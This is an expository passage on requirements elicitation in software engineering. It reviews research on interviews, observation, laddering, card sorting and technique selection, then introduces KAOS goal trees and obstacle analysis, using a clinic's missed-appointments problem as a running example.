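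DNV had added a chat function, hoping to save surveyors' discussions of difficult problems so others could learn from them. The surveyors used it for simple matters and telephoned about the difficult ones. They were also supposed to enter faults into the software during an inspection, but they had time only in short, unpredictable breaks, such as while the crew tested a tank for gas, and entering a fault took too many taps. They took photographs or made handwritten notes instead. In interviews, surveyors had described their work as simpler and more regular than this.

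Sporsem and colleagues conclude that even a few days of observation can be worth the expense. Surveyors and managers largely confirmed the findings when the researchers presented them. But the researchers spent far longer watching surveyors than interviewing them, and the interviews were mainly about the purpose of the new system and how the developers had gathered requirements. Some of the difference between what surveyors said and did may therefore come from the interview questions. The researchers also do not report whether the observations led to better software.

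The surveyors could explain much of what the researchers found. One who preferred the telephone, for example, could say that calls cause fewer misunderstandings and make it easier to reach agreement, but nobody on the development side knew to ask about this until the researchers watched the work. Only the gut feeling is clearly like tying shoelaces, which is hard to put into words, and even there the researchers compiled a list of clues.

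Sutcliffe and Sawyer, in a 2013 talk also titled *Requirements Elicitation*, say that observers discover unknown knowns by chance. For example, an observer who boards on a day without a gas test will not see the surveyor waiting with nothing to do but write up faults. Sporsem and colleagues accept that luck matters for identifying particular requirements, but think it matters less for learning what the users' working day is like.

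## The elicitation interview, step by step

Interviews with clients and users are the most common elicitation technique, even though people often describe their own work unreliably. For *Elicitation Technique Selection*, Hickey and Davis questioned nine well-known practitioners with more than 225 years of combined experience. These experts interviewed mainly to learn about an unfamiliar field or to uncover conflicts and office politics. Neither aim quite covers the clinic, where the manager sincerely believes that patients miss appointments because they forget. An analyst who asked her when the reminder texts should go out would accept that belief without testing it.

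### One interview at the clinic

Suppose instead that the analyst starts by reading. In his lecture slides *Requirements Elicitation*, Steve Easterbrook recommends reading reports, organisation charts, policy manuals and the documentation of any existing system, but warns that documents often don't match reality. The analyst goes through the clinic's appointment policy and a month of its diary. He counts about 30 unused slots a week and finds a leaflet telling patients to ring if they cannot come. He then lists the topics he wants to cover, including how patients book, how they cancel and what the receptionists do when someone doesn't turn up.

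Easterbrook suggests starting with small talk, then asking to record the conversation, with the recorder in plain view and the interviewee free to switch it off. "How long have you run the clinic?" the analyst asks. "Six years in March," the manager says. He tells her that he has read her request for text messages, but would first like to hear what happens around a missed appointment.

"How does a slot end up unused?" he asks. This open question lets her decide what belongs in the answer. If he had asked whether the texts should go out at nine or at noon, he would have accepted the request before he understood it. "People forget," she says. "They book three weeks ahead and it goes out of their heads."

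The analyst follows up with a probe, a question about the answer he has just heard. "How do you find out that someone forgot?" he asks. "They don't come and they don't ring," the manager says. That is true of almost anyone who stays away, whatever the reason. Hickey and Davis used a probe that helps here. They asked their experts whether they would have made the same choice in different circumstances, and those who had described a method they always used invariably said they would do something else. The analyst asks the manager, "Suppose nobody ever forgot. Would every slot be full?" "No," she says. "Some people can't get off work."

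So far she has spoken about patients in general, and Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that people asked for causes this way may offer whatever seems plausible. A specific recent case is easier to check because it has a date and may have left a written record. "Which slot went unused most recently?" the analyst asks. She opens the diary. "Yesterday, ten past ten. Mr Hale." The analyst asks what happened, starting from the booking. "He booked on the second, and yesterday he didn't come." Then she reads out a receptionist's note beside the name. "Rang at two to rebook. Says he tried on Monday but it was engaged." "What was he ringing about on Monday?" "To cancel, I suppose. You can only cancel by phone." "And if the line is busy?" "Then you can't. Mornings are terrible."

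The analyst now summarizes what he has understood. "You asked for texts because patients forget. But Mr Hale remembered, and he couldn't get through to tell you he wasn't coming. So you may also be losing slots to people like him." "And to people who feel better," she says. "They don't bother to ring." He had missed this group, and she might not have thought of it if he hadn't given her a summary to correct.

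The analyst ends by asking the manager whether there is anything he should have asked about. "Talk to the front desk," she says. "They say the phone never stops before ten." Two of Hickey and Davis's experts keep a running list of open issues so that a new one does not derail the conversation, and one of the two ends every meeting by assigning the issues to people. The manager agrees to get the phone system's log of unanswered calls, and the analyst arranges to see the receptionists.

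When the log arrives, it shows that 12 of the previous week's 30 absent patients had rung the clinic before their appointments and failed to get through. They were probably trying to cancel, as Mr Hale was, so a reminder would not have helped. Two in five of the unused slots therefore seem to come from the busy phone line, which the manager did not mention in the request. The log does not explain the other 18 absences, so the analyst will have to ask the receptionists and the patients about those.

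The diary note was lucky, and real interviews rarely go so smoothly. Without it, the analyst could have asked about the next unused slot, and then the one after that.

He still has to write it all down, and a great deal can disappear at this point. In an experiment for Aranda, Dieste and Juristo's *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, students had 90 minutes to write up an interview of about half an hour, and most used nearly all of it. The researchers scored only the written report, so anything that a student heard but left out counted as missed. A useful record also keeps what the client said apart from what the analyst concluded, as the clinic's might:

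| Entry | Where it came from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Send every patient a text the day before | Manager's request | Stated requirement |
| Patients miss appointments because they forget | Manager's belief | True of some, number unknown |
| Patients can cancel only by phone | Manager and leaflet | Agreed |
| Mr Hale could not get through to cancel | Receptionist's note | One case |
| 12 of 30 absent patients rang without an answer | Phone log | Checked for one week |
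| Some patients recover and do not ring | Manager, correcting the summary | Not yet checked |

### Fixed questions and free conversation

The firm might have sent the absent patients a questionnaire instead, offering "I forgot", "I was ill" and "Other" as reasons. This would have reached many people quickly. But the writer of such a form has to choose the categories beforehand, and Easterbrook objects that this leaves users no room to convey their real needs. A patient who gave up on the phone line could only tick "Other". Those who reply may also differ from those who don't, and two people may read the same question differently, which is why Easterbrook insists on testing a questionnaire before using it. At the clinic, a questionnaire would be more useful after the interview, when the analyst knows to include "I couldn't get through".

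Interviews also vary in how much the analyst plans in advance. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) distinguishes structured interviews, which follow a prepared list of questions, from unstructured ones, which have no script. In a semi-structured interview, like the one at the clinic, the analyst adapts the questions to the answers. A fixed list makes an interview more rigorous but can keep new ideas out, while an analyst without one may forget an important topic. The clinic's analyst needed his list to remember to ask about cancelling, but he could not have prepared the question about Mr Hale's call on Monday in advance.

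In experiments, structured interviews have mostly worked better than unstructured ones. In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues describe a study by Agarwal and Tanniru in which 30 people interviewed experts to learn the rules they used to make decisions. Novices with a structured interview did significantly better than both novices and experienced analysts without one. Among those who used unstructured interviews, experienced analysts did about 9% better than novices, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a study of 20 people by Marakas and Elam, a type of semi-structured interview also worked better than an unstructured one, and experienced interviewers identified only about 3% more requirements than novices.

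Reichental (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Interview Techniques*, surveyed people responsible for small software projects about eliciting tacit knowledge. He found no strong effect of how structured an interview was or how specific its questions were. Responses leaned slightly towards more structure and less specific questions, which would fit a list of topics with open questions under each. However, his sample was small and he had not validated his scales.

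The wording of the questions can also give an interview structure. Rogich and Browne tested three ways of questioning in *Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination*: the familiar who, what, when, where, why and how; a technique based on the meaning of what users say; and their own technique, built around the characteristics of the user's task. The idea behind such work is that people recall more when a question gives them something to search for. The manager had little to search for when asked "Why are slots unused?", but she went to the diary when asked "Which slot went unused most recently?"

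### When analysts stop asking

An interview can also fail because it ends too soon. The clinic's analyst could have stopped at "People forget", since that answer was clear and matched the request. Analysts use a stopping rule to decide when they have heard enough, usually without stating it. One analyst stops at the end of a list of topics, another when the last few answers contain nothing new, and a third when the problem seems clear, which would have ended the clinic interview after ten minutes.

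Pitts and Browne pointed out in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination* that the field had many tools for eliciting and representing requirements, but none that dealt with how analysts judge whether they have enough. In their experiment, analysts applied their stopping rules badly and stopped eliciting requirements too early.

For *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation* (2004), Pitts and Browne studied 54 working analysts with at least two years of experience in systems development, and 11 on average. They gave the analysts a requirements problem in a laboratory and identified the rules each one used to decide when to stop gathering information. Analysts who used certain rules elicited more requirements, and more complete ones. Experience influenced which rules people used, but years of experience were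 almost unrelated to the number of requirements they found (a correlation of 0.075).

These results suggest that an analyst's habits matter more than years of experience. But the analysts used their own rules, so those with the better rules may also have been more thorough in other ways.

Prompts can give analysts a reason to continue an interview they would otherwise end too early. Pitts and Browne (2007), in *Improving requirements elicitation*, investigated procedural prompts, which suggest how to continue asking questions without specifying the subject. For example, "Ask for a case that doesn't fit" would work equally well in a clinic or a shipyard. "Ask about the phone line" is a substantive prompt, which only someone who already suspected the phone line mattered could have written. Procedural prompts therefore seem better suited to analysts who don't yet know what they are missing,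 though they can't elicit information the client doesn't have.

### Whether it helps to know the client's field

Berry thought that ignorance of the client's field could help an analyst, while Curtis and colleagues found that thinly spread knowledge of it hurt large projects. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo tested how knowledge of the field affects interviews. Fourteen master's students in Madrid each interviewed a client about a familiar system, a text-messaging application, and three days later about an unfamiliar one, the control system of a battery recycling plant. Two researchers who had studied detailed descriptions of both systems played the clients, answering each question as fully as they could without volunteering more. Each description contained just over 50 requirements, concepts and processes, and a student's score was the percentage of these that appeared in the student's report.

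Three months later, after a course in requirements engineering, 13 of the students repeated the exercise with new topics. This time the unfamiliar topic, share trading, came before the familiar one, university enrolment.

| Average score | Client A, familiar | Client A, unfamiliar | Client B, familiar | Client B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 28% | 25% | 48% | 51% |
| After the course | 46% | 40% | 85% | 62% |

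Neither round on its own showed a significant effect of knowledge. When Aranda and colleagues analysed the two together, familiarity with the subject added a modest 7.3 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 12.0. The students' interviews took about 24 minutes on familiar subjects and 30 on unfamiliar ones. Aranda and colleagues suggest that analysts who know a field may infer what the client needs instead of asking, which would explain both the shorter interviews and the small gain. But the interviews may have been shorter simply because these analysts needed less explained to them.

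An earlier study by Hadar and colleagues gives this suggestion some support. Student interviewers who knew the field asked more specific questions, but some skipped questions whose answers seemed obvious, because they were overconfident or short of time. At the clinic, "How do patients cancel?" is one such question.

People are also poor judges of what they know. Ten of the 13 students in the second round said they were familiar with share trading, and those who claimed the most familiarity got the lowest scores. The researchers interviewed them afterwards and found that they had picked up a little from television news or knew similar applications.

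The choice of client made a much bigger difference than the analyst's knowledge. Students who interviewed client B scored 26.7 points higher than those who interviewed client A, though both clients had learned the same material. The researchers can't attribute the whole gap to the person, because client A's interviews were in English, a second language for him and nearly all his interviewers, while client B's were in Spanish. Still, the gap is a good reason for the clinic's analyst to interview the receptionists as well as the manager.

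Scores were also 20.9 points higher after the course. Training probably helped, but by then the students had practised in two earlier interviews, the subjects were different, and the lecturer who taught the course had played client A. Aranda and colleagues later pooled 12 similar experiments and estimated the benefit of a six-week course at only 5%.

That larger set of 124 participants also allowed them to look at years of experience. On the battery plant, no kind of experience made a difference. On the messaging application, each year of interviewing was associated with a gain of about 4.4 points, and each year of working in industry with a loss of about 2.6. Neither result quite reached statistical significance, and only 29 people gave enough information for the analysis, so the loss in particular may be due to chance.

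### The mistakes of student interviewers

Scores like these measure how much information an interviewer gathers, but not what went wrong in the conversation, which other researchers have studied. For *Common Mistakes of Student Analysts in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2017), a team including Ferrari and Gnesi recorded 18 interviews involving 36 students, from which experts listed nine main communication mistakes. In *Learning from mistakes* (2018), Bano, Zowghi and colleagues compiled the most common mistakes from a role-playing study of 110 students in 28 groups.

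*Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2019) followed students through three interviews. The students' main mistakes were wording questions badly, leaving questions out and putting the interview in a poor order. At the clinic, an analyst would make all three mistakes by opening with "Would nine in the morning suit you for the texts?" and never asking how patients cancel. The opening question invites a yes and settles a detail of the solution before anyone has discussed the problem.

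The students did not improve over the three interviews, whereas students in the Madrid experiment scored about 7 points higher on the second interview of each pair, a difference just short of statistical significance. The studies used different measures, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A student may get more information out of a second client because they are less nervous, while still asking leading questions in a muddled order.

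Feedback may help where repetition does not. *SaPeer and ReverseSaPeer* (Ferrari, 2020) describes a method in which students role-play an interview, look for mistakes in their own and their classmates' performances, and then interview again. In a trial with 43 participants, mistakes fell significantly. Students improved most on definite actions, such as asking probing questions or summarising at the end. Mistakes of manner were harder to correct, and students still left out some questions. This makes sense, since people can practise summarising but may not realise they have missed a question.

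### Real clients

Nearly all these findings come from classrooms and laboratories. In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López collected the weaknesses that researchers had acknowledged in five interview experiments, including Pitts and Browne's study of stopping rules and one by Agarwal and Tanniru. Of the 24 they found, 11 concerned the participants, such as recruiting volunteers for convenience or having them play a role. Pitts and Browne used working analysts, which makes their findings more credible for practice, but only one interviewee. If a change of client can move scores by 27 points, some of their results may depend on how that one person answered.

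The findings on student mistakes probably apply best to real interviews. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo think their results apply to junior developers who are new to elicitation, and a beginner who asks an actor leading questions will presumably do the same with a clinic manager. The small benefit of knowing the field is less certain to hold, because the experiment covered only a first conversation, and the researchers expect that this knowledge might matter more later, when the details come up.

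A further limit of the pooled study, which its researchers acknowledge, is that the results apply only to a strict exchange of questions and answers, whereas on a real project analysts and stakeholders may create requirements together as they talk. The rules of the role-play also excluded the clinic's problem. Clients in the experiments had a complete and correct account of the system and could not lie or hide anything, so a student who recorded everything the client said would get full marks. A student who did the same with the clinic manager's first answer would have written down that patients forget. An experiment closer to her case would give the client a plausible but mistaken explanation and score interviewers on whether they discovered the mistake.

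## Observation and other techniques, and how they compare

The clinic's analyst has arranged to see the receptionists. They keep two slots a day free for emergencies without thinking of it as a rule, so they may not mention it if he interviews them as he did the manager. Several techniques give people something to do besides answer questions. Sitting at the front desk and watching might suit the clinic best, but researchers haven't compared it with interviews, as they have some of the others.

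### At the front desk

An analyst who observes goes where the work happens, stays out of the way and writes down what people do. Suppose he spends Monday morning from eight to ten behind the clinic's front desk. The phone rings almost constantly, and the receptionist lets it ring whenever a patient is standing in front of her. The manager had told him that mornings were terrible, but not that patients at the desk come before callers, perhaps because nobody had ever made it a rule. A second phone line would do little good, since the same receptionist would have to answer it. Letting patients cancel by text would eliminate some of the calls.

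The analyst leaves with notes on events and still has to work out what they mean. Zowghi and Coulin's survey, *Requirements Elicitation*, classes observation among the ethnographic techniques, in which the analyst studies people in their normal surroundings, often for a long time. They consider these techniques very expensive and say they take a lot of skill. People may also work differently when they know someone is watching. The receptionist might pick up the phone faster than usual with a stranger behind her, and the analyst would underestimate the problem.

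Zowghi and Coulin think ethnography works especially well when existing procedures are the reason for wanting a new system, and when the analyst needs to understand how people work together. Both are true of the clinic. For workplaces that are too dangerous to visit, they suggest using scenarios instead, which are step-by-step accounts of the work.

An analyst can also learn to do a worker's job. *Systematizing requirements elicitation technique selection*, by Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo, summarises Beyer and Holtzblatt's argument for this approach, known as contextual inquiry. A worker who has mastered the job may not be good at teaching it, so the analyst acts as an apprentice who watches, asks about what has just happened and then tries the work under supervision.

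At the clinic, the receptionist lets the analyst take a booking. He offers the caller 11.40, the first empty slot in the diary, and she stops him because that slot is for emergencies. She might never have listed this rule in an interview, but she notices when he breaks it. Apprenticing takes more of her attention than observation does, because she has to correct him while patients wait, and he learns only her way of doing the job.

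### Thinking aloud, sorting and laddering

In protocol analysis, a person carries out a task, or works through a case the analyst proposes, while saying aloud what she is doing and why. The analyst records the session, transcribes it and picks out the steps and the reasons. A receptionist filling a cancelled slot might say that she is looking for someone who lives near enough to come at short notice. An analyst who only watched might see which names she chose without learning this.

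But people do not normally talk through a job as they do it, so their account may be incomplete or wrong. Zowghi and Coulin warn that people leave out small steps that they repeat all day. The technique also needs people who can put their reasoning into words. Carrizo and colleagues recommend it for those who explain themselves very well and advise against it for those who explain themselves badly, because a poor session would not justify its high cost. It is therefore a poor way to learn about skills that people have but cannot describe.

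In card sorting, which Sutcliffe and colleagues suggested for the neuroscientist, the analyst asks the expert to sort cards naming concepts into piles and explain the piles. A receptionist might put "vaccination" and "blood-pressure check" in a pile of appointments that she can move at short notice, and "new patient" in a pile that she cannot. The firm would need that distinction to build a waiting list. The cards cost almost nothing, but the analyst must already know the field well enough to write them, because the expert can sort only the concepts on the cards. The piles would also show only which appointments the receptionist is willing to move, not how she moves one.

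In laddering, the analyst starts from one item and asks short questions that lead up to its purpose or down to its details. He might ask a receptionist, "Why do you keep two slots free?" "So we can see an urgent case the same day," she says. "Why the same day?" "Otherwise they go to the hospital." To move down, he asks, "How do you decide that a case is urgent?" "Chest pain, or a baby with a fever. If I'm not sure, I ask the nurse." He draws the answers as a tree, with avoiding hospital visits at the top and asking the nurse near the bottom, and revises it with her as she gives more answers.

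Laddering assumes that the knowledge is hierarchical. That fits the receptionist's reasons but not the events of a busy morning, so laddering would be a poor way to find out about the phone. It also relies on her being able to explain herself. Its advantage over card sorting is that the analyst needs only one item to start.

### Stakeholders in one room

The manager and the receptionists disagree about whether patients should cancel by text or by phone. If the analyst interviewed them separately, he would have to notice the conflict and carry messages between them. A workshop brings them together with someone who can settle it.

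Joint Application Development (JAD) is a structured workshop. Stakeholders meet after settling the main goals and follow defined steps under a specialist facilitator. They mostly discuss what the business and its users need, and they can decide quickly because everyone concerned is present. Brainstorming suits an earlier stage. People produce as many ideas as they can before criticising any, which can lead to requirements that nobody had in mind beforehand and that observation would not uncover.

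Group work is expensive because it requires getting busy people into one room and finding a facilitator who can stop the loudest from taking over. Zowghi and Coulin consider it less effective in highly political situations, which fits Goguen and Linde's warning about mixing people of different status. The Delphi method avoids the meeting by sending participants a questionnaire and feeding the answers back to them until an opinion emerges that represents the group. In the nominal group technique, people put forward ideas and then vote on them formally, so quiet participants at least get an equal vote.

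### One review in three reports

In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) combined results from experiments on elicitation. They concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, appear to be among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience did not seem to matter, and drawing up intermediate representations during elicitation had no significant benefit. Davis and colleagues called these findings preliminary because most of the studies had not been replicated.

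The same group reported on this review twice more, so the agreement among the three reports is not independent confirmation. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos's update, *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2008), describes the original search, which covered publications up to March 2005 and found 564 candidates. The 26 that were selected contained 30 empirical studies of 43 techniques. Dieste and Juristo's *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011), the fullest report of the original review, counts 100 separate results. These yielded 17 conclusions, all about interviews, laddering, sorting or protocol analysis.

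The original experimenters measured effectiveness in many ways, including how much information a session produced, how complete that information was, how long the session and its transcription took, and how hard the technique was to apply. Dieste and Juristo count 50 such measures and the 2008 update counts 60, so there were more measures than studies.

That variety ruled out a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically into one estimate. A meta-analysis needs at least two repetitions of the same experiment, along with averages and variances that many of the papers did not give. Dieste and colleagues instead used a procedure close to vote counting, which can show that one technique is better than another but not by how much. If two studies compared similar techniques on a similar measure and got the same outcome, the researchers took this as a sign of a real effect. They sometimes had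 to decide what counted as similar. For instance, they treated laddering and "hierarchical dichotomization", in which every branch of the tree splits in two, as versions of one technique. They also replaced the names of techniques with codes while combining results, so that a researcher who favoured interviews could not unknowingly bias the results towards them.

The original review left out 27 publications that the researchers could not get hold of. For the update they tracked down 13 of these and found 9 useful, with 13 studies and more than 60 results. Only 3 of the 9 papers resembled other work closely enough to affect the conclusions. The main ones that changed or appeared were these:

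| Comparison | Conclusion | Experiments behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Laddering and sorting | Laddering gathers fuller information | 2 found this, 1 found no difference |
| Unstructured interviews and laddering | Interviews are easier to apply | 2 |
| Unstructured interviews and scaling (rating items against one another) | Interviews are easier to apply and more efficient | 2 |
| Protocol analysis and unstructured interviews | No established difference in transcription time | 1 found protocol analysis slower, 2 found no difference |
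| Unstructured interviews and laddering | Length of session is unsettled | 2 found no difference, 2 disagreed about which is longer |

Combining the old and new evidence, Dieste and colleagues concluded that interviews are the most effective technique overall, with laddering close behind and sorting and protocol analysis well below. They acknowledge that laddering or card sorting may be more efficient in some cases. The table's three conclusions in favour of unstructured interviews rest on the same two papers, published in *Wood and Fiber Science* and *Marketing Letters*. Both papers are about eliciting attributes, such as the qualities by which people judge a product, which is quite different from finding out what a clinic needs.

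### What the experiments left out

None of the conclusions in these reports is about observation, apprenticing or group work. Dieste and colleagues left group techniques for later. The review admitted only parallel trials, in which separate groups use different techniques. A study in which researchers follow surveyors around ships has no second group, so it could not qualify, whatever its findings.

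Much of the evidence also comes from knowledge engineering, where researchers interviewed specialists to build their expertise into computer programs. Several of the experiments in the review tested how best to do this for classification, in which a specialist decides what kind of thing something is. Specialists can use this kind of knowledge in a laboratory. But the receptionist's habit of letting the phone ring occurs only when someone calls while a patient is at the desk, so an experimenter would not see it in a quiet room. The five interview experiments whose limits Carrizo and colleagues catalogued all took place in laboratories.

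The measures also favour talk over observation. Suppose an hour interviewing the manager produces 30 facts about the clinic and an hour observing the front desk produces 8. An experimenter who counts facts will score the interview almost four times as high, even though the manager could have supplied most of her 30 on any day and one of the 8 explains why a second phone line would not help. A completeness score has a similar weakness if the experimenter marks it against a list of what experts could state, because the list omits anything they could not state.

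Protocol analysis is the technique in the review most similar to observation, and its poor results are some evidence that watching someone perform a task does not automatically tell an analyst more than asking about it. However, protocol analysis, unlike observation, requires the person to talk throughout the task, so the result depends on how well she explains herself. In an experiment by Chao and Salvendy that Carrizo and colleagues cite, success with protocol analysis was associated with certain mental skills in the expert, including the ability to express things.

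The experts' level of experience may matter too. In nearly all the experiments, they had a lot of experience of their subject. In one where they had little, the techniques tended to perform equally well, which Dieste and colleagues attribute to the inexperience. If they are right, the ranking may not hold for a client who is new to her job.

The review therefore suggests that a structured interview is a sound way to collect what people are able to say, and that card sorting is unlikely to do better. It leaves open whether a morning of observation adds more than a second interview. The case for observation rests on argument and field studies like the one at DNV.

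### Choosing for the situation

Analysts mostly choose by habit. Dieste, Juristo and Shull (2008), in *Understanding the Customer*, observed that the profession still relied mainly on interviewing customers and showing them prototypes. Carrizo and colleagues wanted something more systematic, and their framework rates 15 techniques against 16 features of the situation:

| The features describe | What the analyst has to establish |
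|---|---|
| The analyst | Training in the technique, experience of using it, experience of elicitation in general, familiarity with the field |
| The informant | How many people can attend, whether they agree, their interest, expertise, ability to explain, free time and distance |
| The problem | The type of information sought, how much is already available, how clear the goals are |
| The process | The time available, and whether elicitation is at its start, middle or end |

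Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo's earlier version, *Study of Elicitation Techniques Adequacy*, defines the limits between a feature's values. For example, an informant counts as an expert after five years in the field, and a group has two to five members. They took most of the features from earlier proposals and experiments, and added five from their own experience, including distance and free time.

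Each technique is rated as recommended, indifferent or not recommended for each feature of a situation. The analyst looks up the features of the current situation and excludes any technique with even one "not recommended" rating. The analyst then ranks the rest by their number of "recommended" ratings, with all features counting equally. If no techniques remain, the analyst considers those whose obstacle is easiest to remove.

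Carrizo and colleagues describe an experienced analyst at a company where many people want a drastic solution to their computer problems but cannot say what it should be. Six techniques are suitable, with brainstorming and JAD ranked highest. The analyst next needs to question a single manager who works far away and explains things poorly. No technique fully suits this session. Prototyping comes closest, with 12 recommendations and one obstacle, the distance, so they advise the analyst to travel to the manager's workplace. Interviewing is not the first choice for either session, though most analysts would have used it for both.

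The recommendations depend on the quality of 240 ratings. Of these, 80 came from published expert opinion and 17 from experiments. Carrizo and colleagues found neither for the other 143, so they used their own judgement. They present the framework as a starting point for others to correct.

They tested it on 11 master's students in software engineering, who chose techniques for written cases at three points in a course:

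| Method of choosing | Chose the open interview | Average number of techniques chosen | Matched an expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 6 of 11 | 1.3 | 3 of 11 |
| After 12 hours of teaching | 1 of 11 | 1.2 | 3 of 11 |
| With the framework | 1 of 11 | 4.1 | 8 of 11 |

Teaching alone stopped the students from choosing the open interview by default, though the researchers had written the cases so that this technique was never the best answer. The last column measures consistency rather than correctness, because the expert also used the framework.

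In a second experiment, the same students elicited requirements for a battery recycling plant in two half-hour sessions. One group used the framework to choose its techniques, and the other chose freely. Everyone chose an open interview for the first session, and the groups did about equally well. In the second session, the group with the framework found an average of 9.8 requirements against 6.2 for the other, a significant difference. However, the table of individual scores reverses the group labels used in the text and the statistical tables. If that table is right, the group with the framework did worse. Carrizo and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of the techniques from that of the selection procedure, and that a count of requirements may not be the right measure.

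## Tracing a request back to its goals

The clinic's analyst now has a request for reminder texts, a log of unanswered calls, notes from a morning at the front desk and an unwritten rule about emergency slots. In goal-oriented requirements engineering, analysts organise such material by purpose. KAOS, one of the main methods, grew out of work by van Lamsweerde and others in the early 1990s. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) expands the name as "Keep All Objectives Satisfied". A goal in KAOS is an objective for the whole system, including the people and devices around the software. The analyst arranges goals in a tree, with the broadest at the top and those that a single person, device or program can meet at the bottom.

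### Building the tree

Documents and interview transcripts already state some goals. To find them, van Lamsweerde's 2001 tutorial, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, recommends searching for phrases such as "in order to" and turning each complaint about the current system into its opposite. The analyst finds goals higher in the tree by asking why a known goal matters, and lower ones by asking how people could meet it. This resembles laddering, but in KAOS the analyst also checks whether the lower goals are enough to secure the higher one.

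Van Lamsweerde uses plans for a train control system in the San Francisco Bay Area to show how asking why a goal matters can reveal a missing one. One goal in the plans was that no train should enter a closed gate. The reason was to keep trains off switches that are set the wrong way. This works only if the gate is closed whenever the switch is wrong, which is a second goal that was missing from the first list.

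The clinic manager wants to text patients so that they remember their appointments, and she wants them to remember so that slots aren't wasted. From that goal, the analyst asks how else the clinic could avoid wasting slots. *Where do Goals Come from* (Regev and Wegmann, 2005) lists "How else" alongside "Why" and "How" as questions for identifying goals.

A KAOS tree has two kinds of branch. In an AND-refinement, meeting all the subgoals is enough to meet the goal above them. In an OR-refinement, meeting any one of the alternatives is enough. The clinic's tree has both:

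- No booked slot goes to waste (needs A, B and C)
  - A. Patients who can come remember to (any one will do)
    - The program texts every patient the day before
    - A receptionist rings every patient the day before
    - The clinic stops taking bookings more than a few days ahead
  - B. Patients who are not coming tell the clinic by noon the day before (any one will do)
    - Patients cancel by replying to the text
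    - Patients leave a message on an answering machine
    - A second receptionist answers the phone until ten
  - C. Another patient gets each cancelled slot (any one will do)
    - A receptionist rings people on a waiting list
    - The program texts the waiting list, and the first to accept gets the slot

To check that A, B and C are enough, the analyst follows a single appointment slot. If the patient can come, A brings them in. If not, B lets the clinic know and C fills the slot. An analyst could easily forget C, because a patient who cancels has done what the clinic asked, even though the slot is still empty.

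The manager's request is the first option under A. Suppose the analyst calls the 18 absent patients whose absence the phone log did not explain, and learns that 10 had forgotten and 8 had recovered. Reminders would then address 10 of the 30 unused slots. The other 20 depend on B and C, and the firm could address them by letting patients reply to the reminder text and by adding a waiting list.

### Dividing the work

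The program cannot remind a patient by itself, because somebody has to supply the right phone number and the patient has to read the text. The analyst therefore keeps asking how each goal will be met, until each one belongs to a single person, device or program that can observe and control whatever the goal refers to.

| Goal | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|
| The diary holds each patient's current number | Receptionists |
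| A text goes out at nine the day before, or on booking if that is later | Program |
| The text reaches the phone | Phone company |
| The patient reads it and remembers to come | Patient |

KAOS uses the word "requirement" only for goals assigned to the software, such as the program's goal here. In Jackson's terms, the program's goal belongs to the specification S, and the other three lines are assumptions about the environment E. The argument has the form E, S ⊢ R, with a goal in place of R.

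Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply the same rule to a nuclear power plant. The software must start an emergency injection when the water pressure falls too low, which indicates a loss of coolant, except during a normal start-up or cool-down. The software cannot detect whether the plant is starting up or cooling down, so the analyst gives that part to the operator, who presses one button to block the injection at those times and another to reset the system afterwards.

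### Looking for obstacles

First drafts of such trees usually expect too much of people. An obstacle is a condition that would defeat a goal and could really occur. If O is the obstacle, G the goal and Dom what the analyst knows about the world, the definition has two parts:

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

Dom ⊭ ¬O

The first line means that if O occurs, G fails. The second means that nothing the analyst knows rules O out.

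To find obstacles, the analyst denies each goal or assumption and asks what could make the denial true. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a program that arranges meetings by email and fails to reach people who seldom check it. The clinic's analyst denies the manager's assumption that the diary holds each patient's current number. The obvious cause would be that patients have changed their numbers. He has the receptionists try all 200 numbers in the following week's diary, and 40 are out of date, so the assumption is false. If the 30 absent patients are typical, about six of them have old numbers, and their slots will stay empty even if everything else works.

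This analysis is limited by what the analyst knows. In van Lamsweerde's handbrake example, the analyst asks how the assumption that only the accelerator speeds up the engine could be false. One answer is that the air conditioning can also speed it up, a very likely obstacle on a hot day. An analyst who did not know this would need to ask a car engineer.

There are several ways to deal with an obstacle. The receptionists could prevent this one by confirming the number at every booking, or limit the damage by ringing patients whose texts fail. The manager could also weaken the goal to reminding only patients with confirmed numbers. In the nuclear plant, one obstacle is that the operator might press the blocking button at the wrong time. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give part of the operator's job to the software, which ignores the button above a certain water pressure because the plant cannot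 be in a normal start-up or cool-down at such pressures.

Each repair can create new obstacles, so the analyst has to repeat the search. If patients can cancel by replying to a text, a stranger who now has a patient's old number could cancel an appointment the patient means to keep. The clinic could ask for a date of birth before it accepts a cancellation.

### Who depends on whom

In a KAOS tree, every goal at the bottom is assigned to someone, but that person may have little reason to meet it. Eric Yu's i* framework, presented in 1993, concentrates on relationships between people, organisations and programs. The analyst draws a link wherever one of them depends on another to achieve a goal, carry out a task or supply a resource. These links help the analyst check whether someone's plan is workable and whether people can keep their commitments to one another.

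At the clinic, the program depends on the receptionists for current numbers, and a patient who wants to cancel by phone depends on them to answer. The clinic depends on patients who have recovered to tell it so, though they gain nothing from it. The tree puts these patients under B with those who could not get through, but the two groups need different things. A second receptionist would help the 12 who had tried to ring, but probably not the 8 who had not bothered. The 8 might answer a text, since that takes less effort.

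KAOS has a partial counterpart to this. The analyst can record what each person wants and avoid giving them a goal that conflicts with their wishes. For example, receptionists who prefer patients to cancel by phone may not be the best people to promote cancelling by text.

### When to stop asking why

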